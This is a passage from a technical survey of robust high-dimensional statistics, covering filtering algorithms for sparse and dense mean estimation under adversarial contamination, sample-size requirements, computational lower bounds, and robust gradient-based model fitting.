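6. Remove one point at random, choosing each with probability equal to its share of the total score, and start again.

If H* is vvᵀ, the score is the squared distance along v. In general, H* is a weighted mixture of perpendicular directions, with weights that add up to 1, and the score is the weighted average of the squared distances along them. Scores are never negative because H* is positive semidefinite, and their average over all points is λ*.

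The threshold is a constant multiple of an upper bound on the inliers' variance. When the filter estimates a mean with identity covariance, this bound is a constant. For gradients, it depends on the noise level and the size of the average gradient. Users normally know neither, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results seem to need both.

### Why it removes mostly outliers

By the main lemma, the inliers hold at most a 1/γ share of the total score whenever λ* exceeds the threshold. The user can choose any constant γ of at least 4, but a larger γ requires a higher threshold. The lemma holds with high probability once n is at least a constant times k² log d/ε. In the 100-dimensional example, the outliers held 79 per cent of the score when the variance was 5.70, just above the 75 per cent that γ = 4 would require.

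For data with identity covariance, the proof splits the inliers' average score into three parts, apart from a cross term that the same bounds control:

1. The true variance of the inliers contributes 1, because the trace of H* is 1.
2. Sampling error contributes at most k times the largest error in any entry of the inliers' covariance matrix. With enough samples this is small.
3. The distance Δ between m and μ contributes at most Δ².

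If Δ is large, the sparse certificate implies that λ* is at least of order Δ²/ε, which is far more than the inliers' Δ² when ε is small. If Δ is small, the inliers' average is at most a constant, and the threshold is a larger constant. In both cases the inliers' share is below 1/γ.

Each removal therefore hits an outlier with probability at least (γ − 1)/γ, or 3/4 for γ = 4. If the removals were independent, about γεn/(γ − 1) of them would be enough to eliminate all εn outliers. They are not independent, since each removal changes the scores in the next round. Liu and colleagues handle this by tracking

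Y = (outliers still in the data) + ((γ − 1)/γ) × (points removed so far)

In each round the second term rises by (γ − 1)/γ, and the first falls by at least that much on average. The expected value of Y therefore never increases, which makes Y a supermartingale. Y starts at εn. If the filter were still running after 1.1γεn/(γ − 1) removals, the second term alone would be 1.1εn, so Y would have risen by at least 0.1εn. Because each step is small, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality shows that the probability of such a rise is exponentially small in εn.

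For γ = 4, the limit is about 1.47εn removals, or 733 points when there are 10,000 points and 500 of them are outliers (ε = 0.05). This is much tighter than the 6εn missing inliers that Diakonikolas and Kane's argument allows, mainly because their argument requires the outliers to account for only half of the score. However, the exponential bound has poor constants. For γ = 4, the probability of exceeding the limit is at most e^(−εn/1173), which is 0.65 for 10,000 points and falls to 0.014 only at 100,000.

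When the filter stops, λ* is at most a constant, and the sparse certificate gives an error of order √ε. A filter for Gaussian data with known covariance could achieve a smaller error by subtracting the identity from Σ̂ and using a threshold close to 1. Liu and colleagues avoid the subtraction because it can make scores negative, and negative scores can't be used as removal probabilities. In return, their filter doesn't need to know the covariance, which matters for regression.

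The main practical difficulty is computing time. The filter solves a new semidefinite program for each point it removes, and according to Iakovidis and Pensia, general-purpose solvers need at least on the order of d⁴ operations per program. For d = 10,000, that is 10¹⁶ operations for each of several hundred programs. Removing a constant number of points per round, as Liu and colleagues suggest, reduces the number of programs but not the time each one takes.

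### The sparse-mean simulation

Liu and colleagues tested the filter on points of the form x(x·G), where x is a standard Gaussian vector and G is a k-sparse vector with entries of 1 and −1. The mean of these points is G. Outliers made up 10, 15 or 20 per cent of the data, and each was as long as G and perpendicular to it. A typical inlier is about √d times as long as G, so pruning by distance cannot catch these outliers.

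In one set of runs, they fixed d at 50 and varied k, solving the relaxation with CVX, a general-purpose convex optimisation package. In the other, they fixed k at 5 and varied d, using a faster solver written for sparse PCA. They always used a number of samples proportional to k² log d/ε. With that scaling, if the theory is right, the squared error divided by ε‖G‖² should not depend on k, d or ε. This ratio, averaged over 15 trials, was nearly constant as k and d varied, and the curves for the three values of ε had the same magnitude.

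Because the outliers are mild, these results are better evidence for the predicted sample size than for the filter's resistance to attack. Ignoring sampling error, the mean would be off by at most √2 ε‖G‖ even if the filter removed none of the outliers. At ε = 0.1, that is a relative squared error of 0.02, well within the order-ε guarantee. A harder test would place the outliers far enough away to ruin the unfiltered mean.

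### Testing the largest entries instead

Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier-Robust High-Dimensional Sparse Estimation via Iterative Filtering*, avoid the semidefinite program altogether. Their filter is for Gaussian data with identity covariance and a k-sparse mean, so it has to check 2k-sparse directions. For such a direction v, the excess variance is

vᵀΣ̂v − 1 = Σ (Σ̂ − I)ᵢⱼ vᵢvⱼ

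and at most (2k)² = 4k² of the products vᵢvⱼ are non-zero. The squares of those products add up to 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the excess is therefore at most the square root of the sum of the squares of the 4k² largest entries of Σ̂ − I. This number, the Frobenius norm of those entries, takes no optimisation to compute. If it is small, no 2k-sparse direction has much excess variance, and the average shortened to its k largest coordinates is accurate.

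In the example with v = (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, …, 0)/2, the outliers raise 16 entries of Σ̂ − I to between 1.1 and 1.2, apart from sampling error. The Frobenius norm of these 16 entries is 4.70, which equals the excess variance along v. For clean data, the 16 largest entries are about 0.2 each, so their norm is about 0.8.

When the norm is too large, the filter uses the same entries to score the points. Let A be the matrix that keeps the 4k² largest entries of Σ̂ − I and is zero elsewhere, and let ‖A‖ be its Frobenius norm. The score of a point x is

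p(x) = (x − m)ᵀA(x − m) − Tr(A)

The average of p over the whole dataset is about ‖A‖². Over clean Gaussian data, if m is close to μ on the relevant coordinates, p averages about 0 with a standard deviation of √2‖A‖. The outliers, a fraction ε of the data, must therefore have an average score of about ‖A‖²/ε. With ε = 0.05 and ‖A‖ = 0.5, this is 5, or about 7 standard deviations. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 clean points score that high, even if A acts along a single direction, which gives p its heaviest upper tail. The filter can then remove the points with the highest scores, as the tail-cutting filter does.

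The scores are reliable only if m is already close to μ on the coordinates that appear in A. There are on the order of k² of these, far fewer than d, so an ordinary filter can estimate the mean on them first. The full algorithm alternates between an ordinary filter on a small set of coordinates and the filter based on A.

With on the order of k² log d/ε² samples, up to further logarithmic factors, the error is of order ε√log(1/ε) with probability at least 2/3. This guarantee improves on the √ε error of Liu and colleagues' filter but requires Gaussian data with a known covariance, whereas their filter also works with some unknown covariances.

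If k is small compared with √d, computing the covariance matrix takes most of the time in each round, at order nd² operations. There are at most εn rounds, and typically far fewer. For n = d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, the worst case is about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations, compared with 10¹⁶ for a single run of a general semidefinite solver. In experiments on synthetic data, Diakonikolas and colleagues report that the filter scaled well, clearly outperformed a range of earlier methods, and came close to the best error achievable without corruption.

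### Finding a sparse direction in corrupted data

The largest entries also help when the goal is to estimate the sparse direction itself. Diakonikolas and colleagues consider Gaussian data with mean 0 and covariance I + ρvvᵀ, where v is an unknown k-sparse unit vector and ρ is the extra variance along it. An adversary can hardly hide this extra variance, because deleting a few inliers lowers it only slightly and adding points can only raise it. But the adversary can create other large entries in Σ̂ − I as decoys.

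The algorithm filters the data using the k² largest entries. It either removes mostly outliers or confirms that the entries should be large, in which case they come from the non-zero coordinates of v. How much the products of coordinates should vary depends on v, which is unknown at first. A rough estimate of v gives a better value for this variation, which then gives a better estimate of v. Repeating this brings the error down to order ε log(1/ε)/ρ. The proof requires on the order of k⁴ samples, up to factors of 1/ε² and logarithms, although Diakonikolas and colleagues think a tighter analysis might reduce this to k².

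### A faster certificate for general distributions

The test on the largest entries relies on Gaussian tails and a known covariance. For several broader classes of distributions, the semidefinite relaxation, with its running time of order d⁴, was still the only known polynomial-time method that achieved a good error with few samples. Iakovidis and Pensia reduce the running time to order d² when k is very small compared with d.

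Faster methods for sparse PCA already existed, but they make assumptions that corrupted data violate. If the covariance is I + θvvᵀ, coordinate i has variance 1 + θvᵢ², so the coordinates with the largest variances reveal v, but they may not for a general covariance matrix. Another recent algorithm takes order d² time if the top eigenvector is sparse. However, outliers can create a dense direction with more variance than the sparse one, and when n is below d, the sample covariance generally has a dense top eigenvector even without outliers. Iakovidis and Pensia construct an input on which the order-d² algorithm fails.

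The algorithm only has to approximate the optimum. Given a covariance matrix, it must either prove that no k-sparse direction has a variance above 2 or return a witness with a value of at least 1. The witness can be a matrix H that satisfies the conditions of the relaxation, or a unit vector with up to a constant times k² non-zero coordinates. A filter can use either kind to score points. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 2, but any fixed factor above 1 gives the same order of running time.

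The algorithm treats coordinates as the nodes of a graph and connects two of them if the absolute value of their covariance is at least a threshold τ.

A coordinate with many strong neighbours gives a witness. Suppose coordinate i has variance 1 and a covariance of at least 0.1 with each of 200 other coordinates. Let u be the direction that weights those 200 coordinates in proportion to their covariances with i. The covariance between the projection along u and coordinate i is then at least 0.1 × √200. A squared covariance never exceeds the product of the two variances, so the variance along u is at least 0.01 × 200 = 2. If the algorithm finds no such witness, it can keep only the r largest entries in each column of the covariance matrix, for a suitable r, without losing any strong neighbour.

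The other fact is that a sparse direction with a large variance contains a tightly connected part that retains most of it. If the variance along some k-sparse direction is R, then some subset of its coordinates lies within L steps of a central coordinate in the graph and supports a direction with variance at least

(R − τk)/k^(1/(2L)) − τk

The terms τk cover the covariances below τ, which the graph leaves out. The root of k comes from an argument that sets those small covariances to zero and raises the remaining matrix to the L-th power. Column i of the result involves only coordinates within L steps of i. If the variance were small within every such neighbourhood, all k columns would be short, and the whole matrix could not have an eigenvalue as large as R. The largest eigenvalue of the L-th power is at most √k times the length of its longest column, and taking the L-th root reduces this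 factor to k^(1/(2L)). For k = 100, the factor is 10 when L = 1, about 1.58 when L = 5 and about 1.26 when L = 10.

The search then takes three steps:

1. Read the covariance matrix once, check each coordinate for an immediate witness, and record its r largest covariances. This takes order d² time.
2. From each of the d coordinates, expand outwards for L rounds, each time adding the recorded neighbours of every coordinate reached so far. This gives candidate sets of at most (r + 1)^L coordinates.
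3. Solve the semidefinite relaxation on each candidate set alone, and return the best solution.

If L is proportional to log k and r is proportional to k², the total time is O(d² + d·k^(O(log k))). The second term grows faster than any fixed power of k but only linearly in d. The total is of order d² when k is at most exp(c√log d) for a small enough constant c, so k can be any fixed power of log d. For d = 10,000, d² is 10⁸ and d⁴ is 10¹⁶.

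The hidden factors are very large, though. For k = 10 and a gap between 2 and 1, the conditions with L = 2 require r to be about 16,000. Each column would then keep more than 10,000 entries, so in a 10,000-dimensional problem every candidate set would contain all the coordinates and the search would save nothing. A larger L permits a smaller r but adds rounds of expansion. The paper has no experiments, so whether a practical version can use much smaller sets remains open.

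### Below quadratic time

Even order d² can be wasteful when n is much smaller than d, because the data consist of only nd numbers while the covariance matrix has d² entries. Iakovidis and Pensia therefore give a version that never computes the whole matrix.

The algorithm first checks randomly chosen pairs of coordinates. If more than about d^1.1 pairs have a strong covariance, this quickly finds a coordinate with many strong neighbours, which gives a witness. Otherwise strong pairs are rare, and a fast method for detecting correlations, based on earlier work by Gregory Valiant, can list them without examining every pair. The search then continues on this list.

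The running time is d^1.72 × k^(O(log k)) if n grows more slowly than any fixed power of d. For a million dimensions, d^1.72 is about 2 × 10¹⁰, while d² is 10¹². However, a witness vector may have many more non-zero coordinates, up to a large fixed power of k, so a filter that uses it needs more samples.

### Two estimation guarantees

To estimate a mean, Iakovidis and Pensia use the new certificate in the random filter described earlier. The scores come from the witness, and only the highest 2ε fraction of them count. The filter stops when the certificate finds no more witnesses. It runs for at most n rounds, and n grows only logarithmically with d, so the total time stays near d² for fixed k and ε.

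They prove two guarantees for a k-sparse mean under strong contamination, each with probability at least 0.99:

| Inliers | Samples | Time, up to logarithms | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance at most 1 in every direction, bounded fourth moment in each coordinate | k⁴ log d/ε | d² k^(O(log k))/ε² | √ε |
| Subgaussian, identity covariance | k² log d/ε² | d² k^(O(log k))/ε^(O(1)) | ε, up to logarithms |

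The heavy-tailed result first divides the data into groups of about 1/ε points and averages each group. A corrupted point spoils only one average, so if the groups are small enough, at most 1 per cent of the averages are bad. The good averages have variance of order ε, so a filter that tolerates 1 per cent corruption with an error proportional to the standard deviation gives an error of order √ε. The sample size has a factor of k⁴ instead of k² because the witness can be a vector with order k² non-zero coordinates, and the clean data must behave well in all such directions.

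Subgaussian data with identity covariance need a more sensitive test, because a filter with an error near ε must detect excess variance far below a factor of 2. Subtracting a multiple of the identity from the covariance matrix makes a small excess large relative to what remains. The certificate algorithm still works after this subtraction, as long as no sparse direction ends up with a negative value.

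Both results allow a shorter search in exchange for a larger error. With a fixed L, the dependence on k falls from k^(O(log k)) to k^(O(L)), and the error grows by a factor of k^(1/(2L)) for heavy-tailed data and k^(1/(4L)) for subgaussian data. For k = 100 and L = 2, these factors are about 3.2 and 1.8. Estimating each coordinate separately would increase the error by a factor of √k = 10. The version that runs in subquadratic time also yields mean estimators, but they need more samples.

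### A gap in earlier proofs

The subgaussian guarantee may improve on earlier work in more than speed. Earlier papers claimed the same error for slower filters based on the semidefinite relaxation, but Iakovidis and Pensia found that two of those proofs, from 2022 and 2024, do not work for general subgaussian data.

The proofs need a sparse form of stability. For every matrix H that the relaxation allows, the average of (x − μ)ᵀH(x − μ) over the inliers must stay close to 1, even after an adversary deletes some of them. Researchers had established this for Gaussian data. To extend it to subgaussian data, the earlier papers used the Hanson–Wright inequality, which shows that a quadratic expression such as xᵀHx stays close to its mean. But the standard inequality assumes that the coordinates of x are independent, and those of a subgaussian vector may not be.

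For example, let x be a standard Gaussian vector multiplied by either 0 or √2 with equal probability. Then x is subgaussian with identity covariance. The relaxation allows H = I/d, for which xᵀHx is the squared length of x divided by d. This is either 0 or about 2, and never close to its mean of 1, however large d is. If the coordinates of x were independent, xᵀHx would be within order 1/√d of 1.

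The average over many samples can still be close to 1, so the stability condition may hold even though the inequality fails for single points. Iakovidis and Pensia prove that the condition holds, using recent results from probability theory to bound the average for all allowed matrices at once. They say this gives the first polynomial-time estimator for general subgaussian data with identity covariance that achieves error near ε with a number of samples polynomial in k, log d and 1/ε. The repair also validates the slower filters that solve the full relaxation. The paper is from September 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check the proof.

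## How many samples does filtering need?

The guarantees for filters apply to a fixed dataset. If the clean points are (ε, δ)-stable, the filter's error is of order δ whichever points the adversary replaces. A filter therefore needs as many samples as it takes for a clean random dataset to be stable. The formulas below leave out constants, which can be large and rarely appear explicitly in the proofs.

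### Dense means

Diakonikolas and Kane show that about d/ε² samples are stable with δ of order ε√log(1/ε) when the inliers have identity covariance and Gaussian or lighter tails. A δ of this size already covers the effect of deletions, so their argument first bounds the ordinary sampling error in a single direction. With n samples, this error exceeds ε with probability about e^(−nε²), ignoring constants in the exponent.

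Stability must hold in every direction at once, but it is enough to check a grid fine enough that every direction lies close to one in the grid. In d dimensions, such a grid has about 2ᵈ directions. With n samples, the probability that stability fails in any of them is at most about 2ᵈ × e^(−nε²), which becomes small once n is well above d/ε². The factor d comes from the number of directions, and the factor 1/ε² comes from the precision required in each.

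A simpler rule gives the same answer and also works under other assumptions. The sample mean of clean data has a squared error of about d/n, so n should be large enough that d/n is at most the square of the error that corruption causes anyway.

- For inliers with identity covariance and light tails, that error is close to ε, so n must be about d/ε².
- If the inliers have bounded covariance, it is √ε, so about d/ε samples are enough, up to logarithmic factors.
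- With identity covariance and a bounded p-th moment, it is ε^(1−1/p), which gives d/ε^(2−2/p). For d = 10,000, ε = 0.1 and p = 4, this is about 316,000.

A filter also has to estimate the covariance, but this doesn't increase the number of samples it needs. With identity covariance, the sampling error in the variance is about √(d/n) in the worst direction, and the filter must raise its threshold by that much. By the certificate lemma, this adds √(ε × √(d/n)) to the final error. That is the geometric mean of ε and √(d/n), so it never exceeds the larger of the two. With bounded covariance, the filter only has to estimate the variance to within a constant factor, which takes about d samples, up to logarithms.

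Robustness to outliers therefore requires almost no extra samples when the mean is dense. Estimating the mean to within ε takes d/ε² samples even with clean data, and the exponential-time grid method needs the same number. Collecting many more samples doesn't help much, because the error from corruption remains. In 100 dimensions with ε = 0.05, going from d/ε² = 40,000 samples to 4 million would reduce the sampling error from 0.05 to 0.005, but the total error would still be at least of order 0.05.

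### Sparse means with unlimited computing time

If the mean is k-sparse, only sparse directions matter, and there are far fewer of them. To specify one, we choose k of the d coordinates and then a direction within them. For d = 10,000 and k = 10, there are about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose the coordinates, but the sample size depends only on the logarithm of this number, which is 77. In general the logarithm is of order k log(d/k), which replaces d in the earlier argument, so about k log(d/k)/ε² samples are enough for an algorithm that can search every sparse direction.

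Without outliers, no search is needed, and we can simply keep the k largest coordinates of the sample mean and set the rest to zero. With n samples, the worst coordinate is off by about √(log d/n), so k coordinates together are off by about √(k log d/n). This error is at most ε once n reaches k log d/ε². On clean data, this estimator is therefore fast and nearly sample-optimal.

With outliers, the exhaustive search needs about as many samples as before. The known polynomial-time algorithms that achieve an error near ε need about k² log d/ε².

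### Where the k² comes from

The extra factor of k comes from checking the covariance, since estimating the mean itself is cheap. Sampling error can change the optimum of the sparse PCA relaxation by up to k times the largest error in any entry of the covariance matrix. The requirement then follows in three steps:

1. For an error near ε, the filter has to detect excess variance of order ε, because the certificate lemma turns an undetected excess λ into an error of √(ελ).
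2. Every entry of the covariance matrix must therefore be accurate to about ε/k.
3. Each entry is an average of n products, so its typical error is 1/√n, and the largest error among all d² entries is of order √(log d/n). Setting this equal to ε/k gives n = k² log d/ε².

For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, each entry must be accurate to 0.01, whereas the coordinates of the mean need only be accurate to ε/√k ≈ 0.03. A single entry reaches an accuracy of 0.01 with 10,000 samples. Making all the entries this accurate in d = 10,000 dimensions adds a factor of log d ≈ 9.2, which gives an estimate of 92,000 samples before accounting for constant factors. With 92,000 Gaussian samples, the typical error of an entry is 0.0033, but the largest error among the 50 million distinct entries is about 0.018. Reducing the largest error to 0.01 would take about 315,000 samples.

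An exhaustive search needs fewer samples because it measures the variance along whole directions, so the errors in the k² relevant entries mostly cancel. The bound for the relaxation assumes that these errors all add up.

The filter by Diakonikolas and colleagues that tests the largest covariance entries avoids the relaxation but needs the same number of samples, up to logarithmic factors. If each of the 4k² entries in the test has an error of √(log d/n), their Frobenius norm is off by up to 2k√(log d/n), which is again of order k times the error of one entry.

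### Fewer samples for an error of √ε

If an error of order √ε is acceptable, about k² log d/ε samples are enough. This follows from the grouping step that Iakovidis and Pensia use for heavy-tailed data, where the filter runs on group averages, of which at most 1 per cent are corrupted. The filter then only has to detect variance that is too large by a constant factor, so the entries of the covariance matrix must be accurate to about 1/k, relative to the variance of the averages. This takes about k² log d averages. Each average uses a number of points proportional to 1/ε, so the total is k² log d/ε.

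Liu and colleagues' filter has the same requirement without grouping. The faster certificate from 2026 needs k⁴ log d/ε for heavy-tailed data.

The table compares the formulas for d = 10,000, k = 10 and ε = 0.1, using natural logarithms and dropping constants.

| Mean | Computing time | Order of the error | Samples | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Unlimited | ε | k log(d/k)/ε² | 6,900 |
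| Sparse | Polynomial | ε, up to logarithms | k² log d/ε² | 92,000 |
| Sparse | Polynomial | √ε | k² log d/ε | 9,200 |
| Dense, identity covariance | Polynomial | ε, up to logarithms | d/ε² | 1,000,000 |
| Dense, bounded covariance | Polynomial | √ε | d/ε, up to logarithms | 100,000 |

Reducing the error from √ε ≈ 0.32 to about 0.1 takes ten times as many samples in both the sparse and the dense case. A fast algorithm that achieves the smaller error needs 13 times as many samples as an exhaustive search.

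At these settings, the fast sparse filter with an error near ε needs more samples than there are dimensions. For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, k² log d/ε² falls below d only when d exceeds about 117,000. In 10,000 dimensions, sparsity stops helping a fast filter once k is above about 33, because k² log d then exceeds d and an ordinary dense filter needs fewer samples. An exhaustive search would still benefit from sparsity at much larger k.

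Procedures that estimate a new gradient from fresh samples at every step multiply these numbers by the number of steps.

### Evidence from statistical queries

Two kinds of evidence suggest that every fast algorithm needs k² samples, though no one has proved it. One comes from *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016), which considers statistical query algorithms. Each query returns the average of a chosen function over the distribution, with an error of at most γ. Answering a query from real data takes about 1/γ² samples. Many standard techniques fit this description, including spectral methods, moment methods and local search.

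Their hard examples are distributions that look like a standard Gaussian in every direction except a hidden one, v. Along v, the adversary uses outliers to make the low-order moments match those of a Gaussian. For example, let ε = 0.1 and let v be a unit vector with ten non-zero coordinates of equal size. Suppose the inliers have mean 0.1v and the outliers have mean −0.9v, both with identity covariance. The overall mean along v is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so the coordinate averages match those of a standard Gaussian. The variance along v is 1.09 instead of 1, but this excess changes 100 entries of the covariance matrix by only 0.009 each.

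An algorithm can look for v by querying the entries one by one, which requires a precision of about 0.009, or roughly 12,000 samples before the logarithmic factor. It can instead query the variance along whole directions, where a precision of 0.09 is enough. Each of these queries takes only about 120 samples, but there are about 3 × 10³³ sets of coordinates to try. The lower bound implies, roughly, that no choice of queries avoids this trade-off.

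The theorem applies to estimating a k-sparse mean of length 1 to within an error of 1/2 in at least 8k² dimensions, with ε = k^(−c/4) for any fixed c between 0 and 1. If the queries have a precision of only about k^(3c/2−1), the algorithm must make at least d^(ck^c) of them, up to a constant in the exponent. This number grows faster than any fixed power of d. Simulating one query at that precision takes about k^(2−3c) samples, which is close to k² when c is small. The bound holds even in Huber's weaker model.

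This result doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture, but it covers only statistical query algorithms and may not hold for algorithms that use individual samples in other ways. It also restricts running time rather than the number of samples, since the exhaustive search is a statistical query algorithm that needs only about k log d samples. Because the target error is fixed at 1/2, the theorem supports the factor k² but not the factor 1/ε².

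The theorem is also asymptotic, and its bound is informative only for very large k. k^(2−3c) exceeds k only if c is below 1/3, and with ε = k^(−c/4), a corruption level of 0.1 would then require k to be above 10¹². The theorem is good evidence about how the requirement grows with k, but it doesn't show that a fast algorithm needs close to 92,000 samples when k is 10.

The same paper finds a similar gap for dense data when the task is to estimate an unknown covariance matrix to within a factor of 2 in every direction. Order d samples are enough with unlimited computing time, while statistical query algorithms need nearly d². The paper also gives an algorithm that reduces the error for a dense Gaussian mean from ε√log(1/ε) to ε under strong contamination. The number of samples is d raised to a power of order √log(1/ε), so this small improvement requires more samples as ε shrinks.

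### Evidence from reductions

The other kind of evidence connects robust sparse estimation to a problem that researchers already believe to be hard. *Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage* (Brennan and Bresler, 2020) starts from the planted clique problem. The task is to tell whether a graph is purely random, with each pair of nodes connected with probability 1/2, or whether someone has also chosen a group of nodes and connected all of them to each other. In a graph with 10,000 nodes, an exhaustive search could detect a planted group of 50, but the known fast algorithms need about √10,000 = 100 nodes. The planted clique conjecture holds that no polynomial-time algorithm can do substantially better.

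A reduction is a fast procedure that converts such a graph into a dataset. If the graph contains a planted group, the dataset looks like corrupted samples with a sparse mean. Otherwise, it looks like pure noise. A fast estimator that needed far fewer than k² samples could then detect planted groups that are supposed to be undetectable. The conversion is delicate because it must reproduce the whole distribution of the data, whereas an ordinary NP-hardness proof can use any hard instance.

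Brennan and Bresler assume that the problem stays hard even when the algorithm receives a small amount of information about the planted group, because they could not base their reduction on the standard conjecture. In one version, the nodes come in known batches and the group contains exactly one node from each batch. They use assumptions of this kind to derive tight trade-offs between the number of samples and computing time for several problems, including robust sparse mean estimation.

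A reduction covers every polynomial-time algorithm, including those not yet invented. If a class of algorithms fails on the starting problem, the reduction implies that it also fails on the target problem. But the reduction's conclusion is only as reliable as the conjecture, which is stronger than the usual one. Brennan and Bresler support the conjecture by showing that statistical query algorithms and low-degree polynomials fail on the modified clique problem, so the reduction and the statistical query bound are not entirely independent evidence. A surprising new algorithm for planted clique would undermine the reduction's conclusion, but not the statistical query bound.

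Specialists think the k² term is probably necessary, but they still treat the question as open. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the term "appears to be necessary", and Iakovidis and Pensia still called this a conjecture in 2026.

### Heavy tails and high confidence

The formulas so far guarantee success with a fixed probability, such as 0.99. Some users need a much smaller failure probability τ, and heavy-tailed data make this difficult even without an adversary. If the variance is at most 1 in every direction, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the error of the sample mean is at most √(d/(nτ)) with probability 1 − τ. For d = 100, n = 10,000 and τ = 10⁻⁶, this is 100. For Gaussian data, the error is of order

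√(d/n) + √(log(1/τ)/n)

which is about 0.14 for the same numbers. The poor guarantee for heavy tails is not just a weakness of the proof. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2021), in *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, show that the error of ordinary least squares regression can grow in the same way, in proportion to 1/√τ.

A filter avoids this problem because it can treat rare, enormous inliers as extra outliers. If each of n samples is enormous with probability 1/n, about one dataset in nine million contains ten or more enormous points. If n is 10,000, removing ten points is like increasing ε by 0.001.

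The 2020 work in which Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that heavy-tailed samples contain large stable subsets makes this precise. With probability 1 − τ, the clean data become stable after the removal of a fraction of order ε + log(1/τ)/n of the points. For inliers with bounded covariance, the certificate turns that fraction into an error of order √ε + √(log(1/τ)/n). Adding the sampling error gives a total of order

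√(d log d/n) + √ε + √(log(1/τ)/n)

for any algorithm that relies only on stability, including the standard filter. Apart from the factor log d, no estimator can do better. Solving for n, an error of order √ε takes about (d log d + log(1/τ))/ε samples.

High confidence takes few extra samples because log(1/τ) is added to the dimension term rather than multiplied by it. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the dimension term is about 921,000 samples, and lowering the failure probability τ to one in a million adds about 138. The usual way to increase confidence is to run an estimator on separate batches of data and combine the answers, which would multiply the sample size by about log(1/τ) ≈ 14. Any estimator still needs at least on the order of log(1/τ) samples.

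The bound can also be much better than one based on d, because its first term depends on the effective dimension. This is the sum of the coordinates' variances divided by the largest variance in any direction. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and their variances are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the effective dimension is below 1.65 however many coordinates there are.

Grouping the data removes the log d factor. The algorithm randomly splits the points into about εn + log(1/τ) groups, averages each group, and runs the filter on the averages. According to Diakonikolas and colleagues, this was the first polynomial-time method to match the Gaussian confidence rate under strong contamination. They left open whether a filter can match this rate without grouping.

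The disadvantage is that the error stays at √ε even if the inliers are Gaussian. A constant fraction of the averages may be corrupted and each has a standard deviation of about √ε, so lighter tails in the original data make no difference. When the covariance is a multiple of the identity and the p-th moment is bounded for some p ≥ 4, filtering the original points is better. The corruption error is then of order ε^(1−1/p), and the confidence term is still additive.

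High confidence requires more extra samples for sparse means if the target error is near ε. The proof requires every entry of the covariance matrix to be accurate to within ε/k, so k² multiplies both logarithms and the requirement becomes k²(log d + log(1/τ))/ε². For the values in the table, a failure probability of one in a million raises the requirement from 92,000 samples to about 230,000.

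## How are filters used to estimate gradients and fit models?

Fitting a model usually means finding the parameters w that minimise the average loss, where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a sample. The usual method, gradient descent, computes the gradient, a vector with the slope of the average loss in each parameter, and moves w a small step in the opposite direction. The gradient of an average is the average of the individual gradients, so each step depends on the data only through a mean. Outliers can shift that mean arbitrarily far, but replacing the ordinary average with any robust mean estimator, including a filter, can limit the error.

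In linear regression, each sample has a vector of covariates x and a response y, and the model predicts y as w·x. With the squared loss ½(w·x − y)², the gradient of one sample is x(w·x − y), the covariates multiplied by the prediction error. A sample can have a large gradient because its response is wrong, because its covariates are large, or both. Much of the earlier work on robust regression assumed that only the responses could be wrong.

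### Filtering at every step

Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, replace the average gradient in every step with a robust estimate:

1. Split the data into T batches, one for each step.
2. At the current w, compute the gradient of each sample in the next batch.
3. Estimate the mean of these gradients robustly.
4. Move w against the estimate. If w leaves the permitted region, return it to the nearest point inside.

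Fresh batches keep the samples independent of the current w, which simplifies the proof. Prasad and colleagues regard splitting the samples into batches as a theoretical convenience that a more complex proof could probably avoid.

Step 3 works with any robust mean estimator, including a filter. For Huber contamination, Prasad and colleagues use the 2016 method of Lai and colleagues. For heavy-tailed data without an adversary, they split the gradients into groups, average each group, and take the geometric median of the averages.

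Let e be the distance from w to the best parameters w*. The analysis requires the error of the estimated gradient to be at most αe + β, for some constants α and β. The bound grows with e because the gradients of clean samples usually vary more when the model fits badly. At w*, β bounds the error.

### Why the errors do not accumulate

Every step uses a slightly wrong gradient, and training may take many steps. Suppose each step multiplies the distance to w* by at most ρ < 1 and adds at most c. After T steps, the distance is at most

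ρᵀe₀ + c(1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρᵀ⁻¹) < ρᵀe₀ + c/(1 − ρ)

where e₀ is the initial distance. The first term vanishes as T grows, and the errors added along the way never total more than c/(1 − ρ). If ρ = 0.5 and c = 0.1, they stay below 0.2 even after a million steps.

For linear regression, ρ and c are easy to calculate. Let the covariates have mean 0 and a variance between a and b in every direction. The true gradient at w is Σ(w − w*), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the covariates. With a step size of 2/(a + b), an exact gradient step multiplies the distance by at most (b − a)/(b + a). The estimation error raises this factor to ρ = (b − a + 2α)/(a + b) and adds c = 2β/(a + b). If α < a, then ρ is below 1 and

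c/(1 − ρ) = β/(a − α)

This limit comes from comparing the true gradient with the estimation error. At distance e, the true gradient has length at least ae, which exceeds the error αe + β when e is greater than β/(a − α). Down to that distance, the estimate still points roughly the right way. If α is larger than a, the error may exceed the gradient at any distance. The same calculation works for other losses whose curvature lies between a and b.

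In simulations by Prasad and colleagues, the algorithm converged more slowly as contamination increased, and beyond a certain level it stayed at its starting point. At 10 per cent contamination, its error was close to 0.1 in every dimension they tried, while the errors of ordinary least squares and several robust methods grew with the dimension. However, the outliers were easy to detect because their covariates were d times as long as those of the inliers, so pruning by distance would also have removed them.

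The estimator requires a value for ε, which users rarely know. Prasad and colleagues fit the model with several values of ε and compare the fitted models in a tournament on separate validation data. For each pair, they find the region where the first model assigns a higher probability density than the second. The model that better predicts the share of validation points in that region wins. The overall winner performed about as well as a fit that used the true ε.

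### Filtering after training

Filtering at every step is expensive because one round of a filter costs more than one gradient step. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, instead train the model as usual and look for outliers afterwards. Their algorithm, also named Sever, works with any standard training method:

1. Train the model on the current data until the average gradient is close to zero.
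2. Compute each sample's gradient at the trained parameters.
3. Run one round of the random filter on these gradients, with a single random cutoff for the scores.
4. If the variance is too small for the filter to remove anything, stop and output the parameters. Otherwise, return to step 1 with the remaining samples.

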